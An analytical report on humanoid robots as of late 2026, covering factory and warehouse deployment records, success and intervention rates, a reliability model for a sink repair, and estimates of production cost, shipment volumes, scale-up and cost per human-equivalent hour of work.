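Eleven months of ten-hour weekday shifts would come to about 2,400 hours for a single robot, nearly twice the running time Figure reports for the whole project. Testing explains part of the difference, because full deployment began about four months after the robots arrived. Breakdowns, pauses in production or a narrow definition of running time could explain the rest.

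The robots had goals for cycle time, accurate placement and interventions. Figure's list of highlights includes an estimated 1.2 million steps but leaves out interventions, the goal most relevant to the sink job. BMW evidently saw enough promise to continue. All About Industries reports that the newer Figure 03 is now doing logistics work at the plant. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes its job as sequencing, which involves more variation than loading the same fixture all day.

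### Digit's totes and Tesla's delays

Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has the longest working record of any humanoid. O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, describes its legs as birdlike and its hands as more like grippers or claws, so it barely looks like a person. Its main job is to move totes, the plastic boxes warehouses use to carry goods. Digit has moved more than 100,000 of them since 2024 at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO.

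Agility reports about 98% accuracy there "while on-task", which could exclude time when the robot was charging, broken or waiting for a person. Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). We can't calculate a work rate from the totes and hours, because the hours cover all nine sites and the tote count covers only one.

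Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody has published totes per robot-hour, the share of time the robots were available for work, or how often a task needed a person. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO. If each worked single shifts for two years, for a combined 12,000 hours, 100,000 totes would be about eight per robot-hour. The actual rate could be much higher if the robots worked far fewer hours or moved many more than 100,000 totes.

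Even the number of robots is uncertain. The parts supplier Schaeffler says three Digits work in its US plants, while Agility lists eight in its slides. Agility's revenue also suggests a small fleet. It earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, none of it from selling robots. Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for each robot of its next model, and at that price its revenue would correspond to three or four robots working for six months. Existing customers may pay less, or not yet pay at all. GXO plans to use Digits at two more warehouses from early 2027, which is some evidence that they do useful work.

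Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has no comparable record. *A Deep Dive Into Agility Robotics* (gabbyssandbox) quotes Elon Musk telling investors that the units at Tesla's Fremont factory were there "primarily for learning, not productive tasks". In October 2026, Musk set a target of late 2027 for customer deliveries. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he cited the hands, durability and AI as reasons. Because these reasons involve both hardware and AI, they give some support to both sides of the debate between Cotra and Lee over brains and bodies.

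The table collects the main results so far.

| Robot and job | Humanoid? | Period | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan and Stretch: picking items, unloading boxes | No | Ongoing use | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Interviews with roboticists |
| DYNA: folding napkins | No | 24 hours | 99.4%, no interventions | One continuous run |
| DYNA: folding towels | No | 3 months | 99% accepted | Quality checks on commercial work |
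| CATL: inserting connectors | Yes | Not stated | 99% | CATL's own claim |
| Figure 02: loading metal parts | Yes | 11 months | 90,000+ parts | Figure's own count |
| Digit: moving totes | Yes, loosely | Since 2024 | About 98% "while on-task" | Agility's own figure |

The percentages are not a ranking, because a failed pick, a badly folded towel and a misplaced tote are different events.

### Why interventions matter more than success rates

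The intervention rate is the number of times per task or per hour that a person has to take over from, correct or rescue the robot. A high success rate reported without it can hide how much people helped. For example, a robot that gets stuck once an hour may still deliver every box if somebody frees it each time.

Loki Robotics has put cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, which are less controlled than factories but more orderly than most homes. Its wheeled, one-armed robot has worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months and can take a rubbish bag out of a building by elevator. But the company says many unusual situations required teleoperation. Epoch AI found little public data on how well the robots performed, so it is unclear how much they relied on human operators during those shifts.

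Epoch AI sometimes treats sustained commercial use as evidence of reliability. It infers that the underwater robots it assesses are well over 99% reliable because several organisations have used them for several years. This inference is reasonable for a robot that works alone at a depth where nobody can easily rescue it. It is much weaker for a robot in a warehouse or factory, where a customer may tolerate frequent rescues because it wants to learn about the technology or because the robot maker is paying the people who do the rescuing.

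Companies make success more likely by choosing where their robots work. The Chinese carmaker XPeng, for example, plans to send about 98% of its IRON humanoids to commercial partners. Modern Robotics' *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026) lists store guides and museum guides as the jobs the company considers most viable. Guides have to walk and talk but rarely have to handle objects. Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, estimates that of about 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide last year, only the low thousands are doing useful work. Nexithon Technologies reports that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment.

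Choosing an easy site for the first robots is good engineering. A company that sent them into old kitchens would break a lot of valves and learn little about why. But because factories are easier sites than homes, we can't assume that a robot will succeed as often in a home as it does in a factory.

Viewers often can't tell from a maker's video whether the robot is acting by itself. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten such videos for a statement that it was. Three had one, all from Figure, and another was partly labelled. Five had no statement, and the site could not check the last. The robots in the unlabelled videos may well be autonomous.

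### Whether anyone has a NEO at home

NEO, made by 1X, is the humanoid that has come closest to reaching ordinary homes. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall, has a soft body and runs for four hours on a charge. 1X opened preorders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. By the end of November 2026, nobody had confirmed that a customer had received one.

Accounts of the delivery date conflict mainly because 1X gave different dates to different groups. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised "priority delivery in 2026" to people who paid the full price for early access, and later delivery to subscribers. Buyers outside the United States would mostly have to wait until 2027.

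1X then softened the promise. On 30 April 2026, 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, told customers in *NEO Factory* (2026) that some would get their robots that year and some later. The company was giving priority to its own staff, who were testing NEO in their homes. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X planned to deliver to its first private customers by the end of the year. On 30 November, Modern Robotics still described NEO as available for preorder in the US, with "no confirmed customer delivery yet".

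Modern Robotics is a small site, and a few early customers might have received robots without announcing it. Still, the best-supported count is zero confirmed customer deliveries, plus an unknown number of robots in employees' homes. Those homes are useful for testing, but a 1X engineer is likely to know what confuses the robot and to be unusually patient with its mistakes.

We can't learn much about robots in use from the size of the waiting list either. 1X says people booked 10,000 NEOs in five days. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a deposit buys a place on a waitlist for an invitation to purchase, with no promise of when the invitation will come. The deposit was $200 and refundable. Ten thousand deposits would total $2 million, compared with $200 million if all those people bought a robot outright.

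By April, 1X had made 17,000 motors at its California factory, which puts a rough upper limit on early production of its NEO robot. Each NEO has two hands, each with 22 independent motor-driven movements. If the total includes hand motors, it was enough for fewer than 400 robots, even with none left for the arms and legs. 1X's figure of up to 10,000 robots a year is the factory's capacity rather than its output.

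Home robots have been delayed before. Humanoid Guide's *1X to Test Humanoid Robots in Hundreds of Homes by 2025* reported that 1X planned to have a previous model in "a few hundred to a few thousand" homes by the end of 2025. 1X also had to build a factory, so the delays don't prove that NEO works badly, but they do mean there is no record of how it performs in the homes of people who don't work for 1X.

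### How expert mode changes what counts as success

When NEO can't do a chore on its own, its owner can schedule a session in which a person, called a "1X Expert", guides the robot remotely. The owner must approve the session. The operator sees through the robot's cameras with any people blurred out, and must stay out of areas the owner has marked as off-limits in an app, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. 1X can use the recording to train NEO to do the chore alone next time.

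The launch announcement presented help from experts as a backup for unfamiliar chores. It said NEO would do other tasks by itself from the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights. But Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reported that experts would do most tasks at launch. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried NEO found it slow and prone to errors, and saw it do nothing autonomously. That test is now more than a year old, and the AI may have improved a great deal since, but no one outside 1X can know unless the company publishes how often experts step in.

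Expert mode is a reasonable way to sell a robot that is still learning, since a customer who wants clean dishes may not care whether a person or the AI controls the arms. But a finished chore then doesn't show that the AI can do it alone, and even an accurately reported success rate can be misleading.

Suppose a household gives its robot 100 chores. The robot knows 60 of them and completes 57. An expert takes on the other 40 and completes 38. The maker could truthfully say that the robot finished 95% of its chores and that it succeeded 95% of the time when working alone. But the AI completed only 57 of the 100 chores without help. Both percentages are higher because the difficult chores went to the expert and didn't count against the AI.

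The right measure is therefore the share of all requested chores, including those the owner gave up on, that the robot completed with nobody controlling it. If that share rises month by month in the same homes, the robot is learning. Fewer expert sessions would be weaker evidence, since owners might just have stopped requesting hard chores.

For the sink job, an expert session could double as the remote-plumber test described earlier, showing whether NEO's hands are good enough.

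### Twelve steps in a row

The 98% or 99% success rates that companies report for their working robots are for one tote or one connector. The table repeats the earlier calculation for the sink job's twelve steps using rates like these, again assuming that the steps are independent and equally reliable.

| Success at each step | Whole job, no retries | One retry allowed at every step | One retry at the seven safer steps only |
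|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 97% | 76% |
| 98% | 78% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 89% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.99% | 99.5% |

A robot that couldn't retry failed steps, and was as reliable at each one as Digit is with totes, would fail at more than one in five sink jobs. With the reliability CATL claims, it would fail at about one in nine. Only the highest estimate for warehouse arms, 99.9%, gives a job success rate that a plumbing company might accept.

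The success rates in the last column are lower because they assume no retries at the five steps that can flood the kitchen. A second try can't undo a snapped valve. If each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time, even unlimited retries at the seven safer steps would raise the job's success rate only from 76% to 77%.

That column is somewhat pessimistic, because a leaking drain joint does little harm if the robot finds it while the bucket is still in place and refits the joint. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the robot would make a bad joint in about 10% of jobs and miss one in 20 of those leaks, leaving about one house in 200 with a drip. The final check therefore matters more than any other single step, but none of the laboratory tests described earlier included a similar check.

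The robot could shut off the water to the whole house before touching the old supply valve under the sink. If the old valve then broke, someone would have to go and buy a new one, but the water wouldn't ruin the floor. This works only if the robot can find the main valve, which may be in a basement or under a cover in the street, and if that valve is in better condition than the one under the sink.

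The table is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. A robot that can't grip a wet, greasy nut will probably fail the same way the second time. If half of all failures repeat like this, allowing one retry at every step raises the whole-task success rate of a robot that is 95% reliable at each step from 54% to 73%, rather than to 97%. Human plumbers get more from a retry because they change something first, such as the wrench or the angle.

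A robot that performed each of the five risky steps correctly 99.9% of the time would make a mistake at one of them in about one job in 200, or about five times a year if it did 1,000 repairs. Many of these mistakes would cause only a drip, but one burst valve a year in a customer's kitchen could cost more than the robot earns from many successful repairs.

Showing that a robot is this reliable would also take far longer in homes than in a factory. By the rule of three, its makers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be reasonably sure that a step fails less than once in 1,000. The G2 came close to that number in one eight-hour shift because a seat-belt part arrived every 13 seconds. Tests on old shut-off valves would be much slower, since each informative attempt requires another house.

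## What a humanoid robot costs to build and to buy

In late 2026, list prices for humanoid robots ranged from $1,688 for the Nori A3 to about $200,000 for Agility's Digit. These robots differ greatly, but much of the confusion about cost comes from comparing figures that measure different things.

### Parts, production and price

The bill of materials is what a maker pays for the parts of one robot. The full production cost also includes assembly, testing, spoiled parts and running the factory, and some accounts add a share of the development cost. The sale price is what the customer pays. It can be far above the production cost, or below it if the maker accepts a loss to win customers.

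Figures from Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the G1, suggest that a humanoid can sell for much more than it costs to make. According to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), Unitree's revenue from humanoids was 868 million yuan in 2025, when it shipped more than 5,500 of them. That is an average of at most 158,000 yuan (about $23,000) each. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was about 60% across its core businesses, which include robot dogs. If humanoids had the same margin, each cost about 63,000 yuan ($9,000) to make.

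The best-known cost estimates come from Bank of America, whose analysts put the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid at $35,000 in 2025 and expect them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* that the analysts also estimate a Western company spends $90,000 to $100,000 to produce each pilot robot. These are outside estimates rather than figures from a manufacturer's accounts, and in the same research note the analysts predict three billion humanoids by 2060.

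The Chinese figure covers only parts, while the Western one is the cost of producing a whole robot at the pilot stage, so the two figures don't show that Western robots cost nearly three times as much as Chinese ones. Lichtenberg's article later conflates the two kinds of cost when it mentions "today's $35,000 factory robot".

The bank's $35,000 is also $12,000 more than Unitree's average sale price, and Unitree made a healthy profit. The bank probably had a larger or better-equipped robot in mind. The consultancy Roland Berger, in *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), estimates that the components of an advanced humanoid cost about three times as much as those of an entry-level one. Figures vary even within China. Jiang Lei, chief scientist at a government-backed robot centre there, gave a lower figure of about 100,000 yuan ($14,500) per humanoid, according to Chen Cong.

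### Where the money goes

Actuators account for most of the cost. In a humanoid, an actuator usually combines a motor with a reducer, a set of gears that lowers the motor's speed and increases its turning force. The shares below come from McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The last column applies them to the bank's $35,000 and is only a rough guide.

| Component | Share of parts cost | On a $35,000 bill |
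|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $14,000–21,000 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $3,500–7,000 |
| Computer and control | 10–15% | $3,500–5,250 |
| Frame and structure | 5–10% | $1,750–3,500 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $1,750–3,500 |

Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. Hands are missing from this list because McKinsey's category for them covers only components that makers buy separately.

*Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) reports an analysis that breaks down the cost of the Optimus Gen 2 by body part. The analysis put the robot's parts at about $55,000, including about $21,000 (38.6%) for the legs and related hardware and about $9,500 (17.2%) for the hands. The remaining $24,500 or so covers everything else, including the arms, torso, computer and battery. We can't add these percentages to McKinsey's, because McKinsey counts a knee motor as an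 actuator, while this analysis counts it as part of a leg.

Legs are therefore the most expensive part of this robot, and the sink job doesn't need them. Without legs, the parts would cost about $34,000, plus the cost of a wheeled base. Mobile ALOHA, the Stanford robot that cooked a meal under remote control, had a wheeled base and would have cost about $20,000 without the operator's equipment. However, a wheeled robot may need a ramp or someone to lift it up the front steps.

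Joint actuators account for more than 50% of the parts cost in simple humanoids but just over 30% in ones with dexterous hands and advanced sensors, according to Interact Analysis estimates cited by the robot maker Humanoid. The share falls because the hands and sensors add to the total cost, not because the joints are cheaper. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, models the costs of low-cost, mid-range and high-end humanoids and identifies flexible hands as the biggest bottleneck.

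Jiang said that computing costs 20,000 to 30,000 yuan per robot, or 20–30% of his total. This is compatible with McKinsey's lower estimate of 10–15%, because a good computer costs about the same in a cheap robot as in an expensive one. Jiang's figure comes to about $2,900–4,300, which would be 8–12% of the cost of a $35,000 robot. As robot bodies get cheaper, the computer will account for a larger share of the total cost.

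### What buyers get for the money

The table gives list prices from Modern Robotics, before tax, shipping and import duty. The entry for the Nori A3 comes from *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026).

| Robot | Price | Who can get one | What we know of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Buyers of a batch of 100 in autumn 2026 | Owners train it themselves |
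| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | Anyone, online | Carried a tool on a building site under remote control, 18 times slower than a person |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | US preorders; no confirmed deliveries | Designed for chores, with remote experts for those it can't do |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | Anyone, online | We have no success rates for chores or repairs |
| Agility Digit | About $200,000 | Businesses | Has moved 100,000 totes, with 98% accuracy "while on-task" |
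| Figure 03 | Not published | Business partners | Sequences parts at BMW |

The robots with the best working records are expensive. Stretch, the warehouse robot that unloads boxes, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, according to Epoch AI. No robot in the table at the G1's price has a similar record. High prices partly reflect small production runs and the demands of business customers, so skilled robots may not have to be expensive.

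The G1's low purchase price covers only the robot. Someone who buys one to fix sinks also needs control software that can do the job, which nobody sells yet, or must pay a person to operate the robot. Repairs to the robot and supervision cost extra.

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. About 69% of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres rather than to buyers who wanted finished work, down from 83.8% a year earlier. The average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000. That drop could be due to more customers choosing small robots, so it doesn't show that production costs fell by the same amount.

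Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) finds a similar pattern. More than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research and data collection, and another 19% were guides and other service robots. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Some of these were in pilot projects, so fewer than that were doing a worker's job.

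Price could be a serious obstacle to selling humanoid robots for homes. Chen Cong cites a survey by the consultancy Altman Solon of more than 1,000 American consumers, in which 69% would not pay over $5,000 for a household robot and 25% would not buy one at any price. NEO costs $20,000, four times that limit. Epoch AI thinks a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. Both could be right, since one US household in a hundred would be about 1.3 million buyers, and people might pay more for a robot they had seen do chores in a neighbour's home.

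### Counting the robots

Published volumes for 2026 differ partly because some count shipments and others production, over different periods. Modern Robotics reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 16,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter. China's industry ministry put production in China at more than 40,000 by the end of June, apparently over six months. Even counts for the first half alone differ by a factor of two.

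| Who counted | What they counted | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipments worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipments worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Committee of 100, a Chinese industry body | Shipments by Chinese makers | Over 40,000 |
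| China's industry ministry | Production in China | Over 40,000 |

The two lowest counts and the alliance's count are from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The committee's count is from Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), and the ministry's is from Zhang Jiaqi's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026).

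Makers keep some of the robots they build for testing, for collecting training data or for their own factories, and hold others in stock. Analysts also differ in what they count. Morgan Stanley's forecasts, for example, include only sales to outside customers, not prototypes, pre-order trials or internal use, according to Global Times (2026). These differences could explain why production was perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 higher than shipments, though that would be a lot of robots for the makers to keep.

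They can't explain the committee's figure, which is supposed to be for shipments. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that it represents 97% of the global total. None of the three research firms found nearly that many. The committee may use a broader definition of a humanoid, or may have counted robots as shipped once they were built.

The ministry's figure could instead be a running total that includes robots made before 2026, which would remove most of the conflict with the research firms' counts. Zhang Jiaqi gives the total "by the end of June" but no starting date. China made about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, and the research firms counted roughly 20,000 to 25,000 more in early 2026, for a total of a little over 40,000. The match may be a coincidence, and Chen Cong attributes the whole 40,000 to the first half of 2026.

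The research firms disagree about individual companies. Counterpoint credits Unitree with more than 7,000 robots in the first half of the year, while IDC credits it with about 5,000. Counterpoint also includes Galbot, which makes humanoids on wheels. For the third quarter, however, Counterpoint's count of over 16,000 is very close to Smart Analytics Global's. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that this brought Counterpoint's total for the year to more than 38,000.

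Customers therefore probably received about 35,000 to 40,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. For the full year, Counterpoint expects more than 50,000, and Smart Analytics Global forecast 60,000, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The ministry expects production to pass 100,000.

Figure's target of 12,000 humanoid robots a year is well above its reported output. Barrientos reports in *Figure Claims 12,000 Humanoid Robots Per Year* that the company went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under four months. It made about 55 a week, which would be 2,900 a year. Making one every hour, nonstop, would produce 8,760 a year, so the target requires a faster line or a second one.

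### What the bank's forecast implies about learning

Unit costs usually fall as manufacturers gain experience. The learning curve describes this with a formula:

cost = C0 × (N/N0)^(−b), where b = −log2(1 − learning rate)

C0 is the cost of a robot when makers have produced N0 robots in total, and N is the total at some later date. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32, and ten doublings cut the cost to about 11% of what it was.

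In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that the cost of a humanoid falls 20% each time production doubles. Solar power became cheaper at about that rate, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. From a starting cost of $100,000 per humanoid, a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would bring the cost down to about $11,000.

Bank of America doesn't need such a high rate to reach its forecast. It expects annual shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. Lichtenberg gives the growth rate as 86% a year, but those two figures imply 91%. The learning rate follows in four steps:

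1. At 91% growth, makers would ship about 2.4 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030.
2. They had made roughly 20,000 by the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives most of that total, and the rest is an allowance for earlier years.
3. Going from 20,000 to 2.4 million takes about 6.9 doublings.
4. Parts fall from $35,000 to $17,000, or to 49% of their starting cost. Spread over 6.9 doublings, that is a fall of about 10% per doubling (b ≈ 0.15).

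The learning rate would be slightly above 10% because the bank expects parts to cost less than $17,000. Errors in the robot counts would barely change this rate. If makers had already built 40,000 robots by the end of 2025, it would be 11%. It would also be about 11% if shipments grew as fast as the bank expects but started at 55,000 in 2026 instead of the bank's 90,000. The lower figure is closer to the research firms' forecasts.

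With the same shipments and Todd's 20%, the parts would cost about $7,500 in 2030. The bank forecasts a higher cost than this, even though its sales forecast is ambitious. Some caution about cost is sensible because many of the parts are not new. Manufacturers already make seven billion cameras a year, so supplying a million robots won't make cameras much cheaper. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* notes that many important components overlap with those of electric vehicles, whose makers have already learned many of the ways to lower production costs.

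Recent experience supports a faster fall. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had been dropping by 40% a year, compared with the 15–20% the bank had forecast. If production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, as one estimate suggests, a 40% yearly fall works out to about 23% per doubling. That is close to Todd's assumption, but early savings may be the easiest to find, and production can't keep doubling every six months for long.

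### How fast factories could respond

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots manufacturers could build by the end of 2030 if a company released control software at the end of 2027 that let robots do most manual jobs. Such software would create enormous demand for robots. The study assumes that human engineers and workers run the factories.

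Denain and Rivière's first method projects humanoid production from past surges in demand. US production of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year until the Second World War increased demand, and then by a factor of 2.8. For tanks, the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47. In the most comparable cases, a sudden increase in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Three years of wartime-style growth would then take it to 10–30 million a year.

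Their second method is to examine possible obstacles to production. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and staffing them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

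The floor-space estimate is the weakest part. It assumes that Agility's factory can reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, but the factory actually makes 150 to 500. Car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot as the study assumes for robots, which suggests that the goal is realistic, but no humanoid factory has shown that it can produce robots at that rate.

Gears impose a tighter limit. The robot in the study uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. They also make 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and each robot uses four, so the limit is the same. The world's supply of suitable motors would be enough for about 4.5 million humanoids a year, and cameras and batteries are hardly a constraint.

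Reducers require precise machining, but they don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10 to 30 times in response to a surge in demand. Given both factory capacity and reducer supply, they consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably simple hands. Complex hands could triple the number of reducers in a robot, so one with hands suited to plumbing might be harder to mass-produce than one that carries boxes.

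The supply of magnets depends on politics as much as on industry. Robot motors rely on strong permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes most of the world's supply. In April 2025, Musk said that Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected Optimus. High worldwide motor production does little to help a company that can't import the magnets. Chinese manufacturers, which already ship about 95% of the world's humanoids, would be much less exposed.

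Todd's estimate is far higher. He suggests that converted car factories could produce a billion robots a year. At six planetary reducers per robot, that would take 6 billion reducers a year, about 2,000 times the current supply, so factory space alone would not be enough. In a reply to *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong, one reader guessed that production could reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. That guess depends on AI designing better robots and running the expansion, both of which Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out. They also leave out robots that build other robots, which could speed up growth after the first few waves of production.

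Tens of thousands of humanoids already exist, so no new factories are needed if the milestone is a single repair. If the milestone is a robot plumber that people in most towns can hire, it might be reached years after the software is ready, because factories take time to build.

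## What an hour of humanoid work costs

The cost of using a $20,000 robot depends on how long it lasts, how fast it works and how often somebody has to help it. To compare the robot with a plumber or a cleaner, we need the cost of a human-equivalent hour, which is the amount of work a person finishes in an hour, however long the robot takes to do it.

### From purchase price to finished work

The formula is

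cost per human-equivalent hour = (P/H + M + E + s × w) ÷ (v × f)

P is the robot's price and H is the number of hours it runs before it wears out. M is the cost of maintenance and E is the cost of energy and computing, both per hour of running. A person supervises the robot for a share s of the time, at an hourly wage w. The robot works at speed v relative to a person and finishes a share f of its jobs. The first bracket is the cost of running the robot for an hour, and dividing it by v × f gives the cost of finished work.

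The values below are illustrative and describe no particular robot.

| Term | Assumption | Cost per hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $20,000 over 6,000 hours | $3.33 |
| Maintenance | | $2.00 |
| Energy and computing | | $0.50 |
| Supervision | 20% of the time, at $20 an hour | $4.00 |
| Total | | $9.83 |

Suppose the robot, which costs under $10 an hour, works at a quarter of human speed and finishes 80% of its jobs. It then does 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 hours of human work for every hour it runs, so it needs five hours to match one hour of a person's work. Those five hours cost about $49, nearly twice the $25 an hour in the forecast that Newman discussed.

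Changing one assumption at a time shows which terms matter most.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $49 |
| The robot costs half as much, or lasts twice as long | $41 |
| The robot is free | $33 |
| It needs half as much supervision | $39 |
| It needs no supervision | $29 |
| It finishes every job | $39 |
| It finishes only 40% of its jobs | $98 |
| It works at half of human speed | $25 |
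| It works at human speed | $12 |

Either doubling the robot's speed or removing the supervisor saves more than getting the robot for free, but only if the robot is fairly cheap. At $200,000, about the price of Agility's Digit, the same assumptions give a cost of $199 an hour, of which $167 is the purchase price.

Energy affects the hourly cost least. Free energy and computing would take only $2.50 off the $49. Ľuboš Saloky, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, lists high energy use among the reasons that humanoids remain experimental. High energy use is a problem more because it drains the battery than because it adds to the cost.

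With a person supervising it 20% of the time, the robot saves no human labour. It takes five hours to do an hour's work, so the person spends one hour supervising it, the same time they would need to do the job themselves. A robot saves human labour only if the supervised share of its time is smaller than v × f, and here both the share and the product are 0.2.

The formula also underestimates the cost of unreliable robots, because it counts only the time wasted on an unfinished job. A failed attempt at folding a shirt leaves the shirt no worse off, but a robot that removes a sink's trap and can't finish the repair leaves the sink unusable until a plumber comes.

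### Why estimates run from $2 to $40 an hour

Published figures for the hourly cost of a robot differ by a factor of about twenty. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, attributes the differences to what each figure includes. Roland Berger's $2 covers energy, software, network connection and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. JPMorgan's estimate is $10 to $12. In reports on early industrial deployments, the figure is more than $35, which can include the costs of equipment, installation and extensive supervision, divided over few working hours.

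Agility has published the most detailed account of these costs, in the filing for its planned stock-market listing. Huxiu's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026) lists about $200,000 for the company's next Digit robot, $20,000 for setup, and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or about $400,000 over five years. The hourly cost depends on how many hours the robot works in that time.

| Hours worked per year | Cost per hour of running | Cost if two robots do one person's work |
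|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $80 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $40 |
| 6,200 (Agility's plan) | $13 | $26 |

Agility compares these costs with $30.50 an hour for a human worker, including benefits and other employment costs. Chaddha and Minevich note that Digit becomes cheaper than that worker only if it runs for more than about 2,700 hours a year.

That threshold assumes an hour of Digit's time replaces an hour of a person's. The last column uses JPMorgan's estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. On that basis, Digit would cost less than the worker only on Agility's most ambitious schedule, about 120 hours a week for five years. The new model may be faster than the humanoids JPMorgan had in mind, but nobody has shown that yet.

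Agility also told investors that a customer could recover the purchase price in about 1.1 years. Huxiu points out that this figure leaves out the set-up cost and the annual fee. With both included, the payback time is about 1.4 years (220,000 ÷ (190,000 − 36,000)), still assuming the 120-hour week.

### Service life, repairs and speed on the job

Agility plans for 31,000 hours of work per robot, but no public record shows how long a single humanoid lasts. Figure reported 1,250 hours for its whole project at BMW. If the project's two robots shared those hours equally, each ran for about 625, or about a tenth of the 6,000 in the illustration. The newer Figure 03 robots work longer days there, about 16 hours according to Chen Cong, but they only arrived in June 2026.

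The hourly cost depends heavily on how long the robot lasts. If the $20,000 robot wore out after 625 hours, a human-equivalent hour would cost about $190 instead of $49.

We know even less about the cost of repairs. Agility's $36,000 a year covers both repairs and software, and is 18% of the robot's price. The same percentage of a $20,000 robot would be $3,600 a year, or $3 an hour if the robot ran for 1,200 hours a year. The $2 in the illustration may therefore be slightly low. In Lee's example, an elbow motor fails every week. At $500 per repair and 40 hours of work a week, maintenance would cost $12.50 an hour, and a human-equivalent hour would cost about $102.

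Batteries affect the hourly cost by limiting how many hours a robot can work. NEO runs for four hours on a charge. Epoch AI gives about two hours for the best four-legged robots and 10 to 20 for wheeled ones. If NEO needed four hours to recharge, it could work 84 hours a week, plenty for a household but too few for Agility's schedule. A company could swap batteries instead of waiting, but it would have to buy spares.

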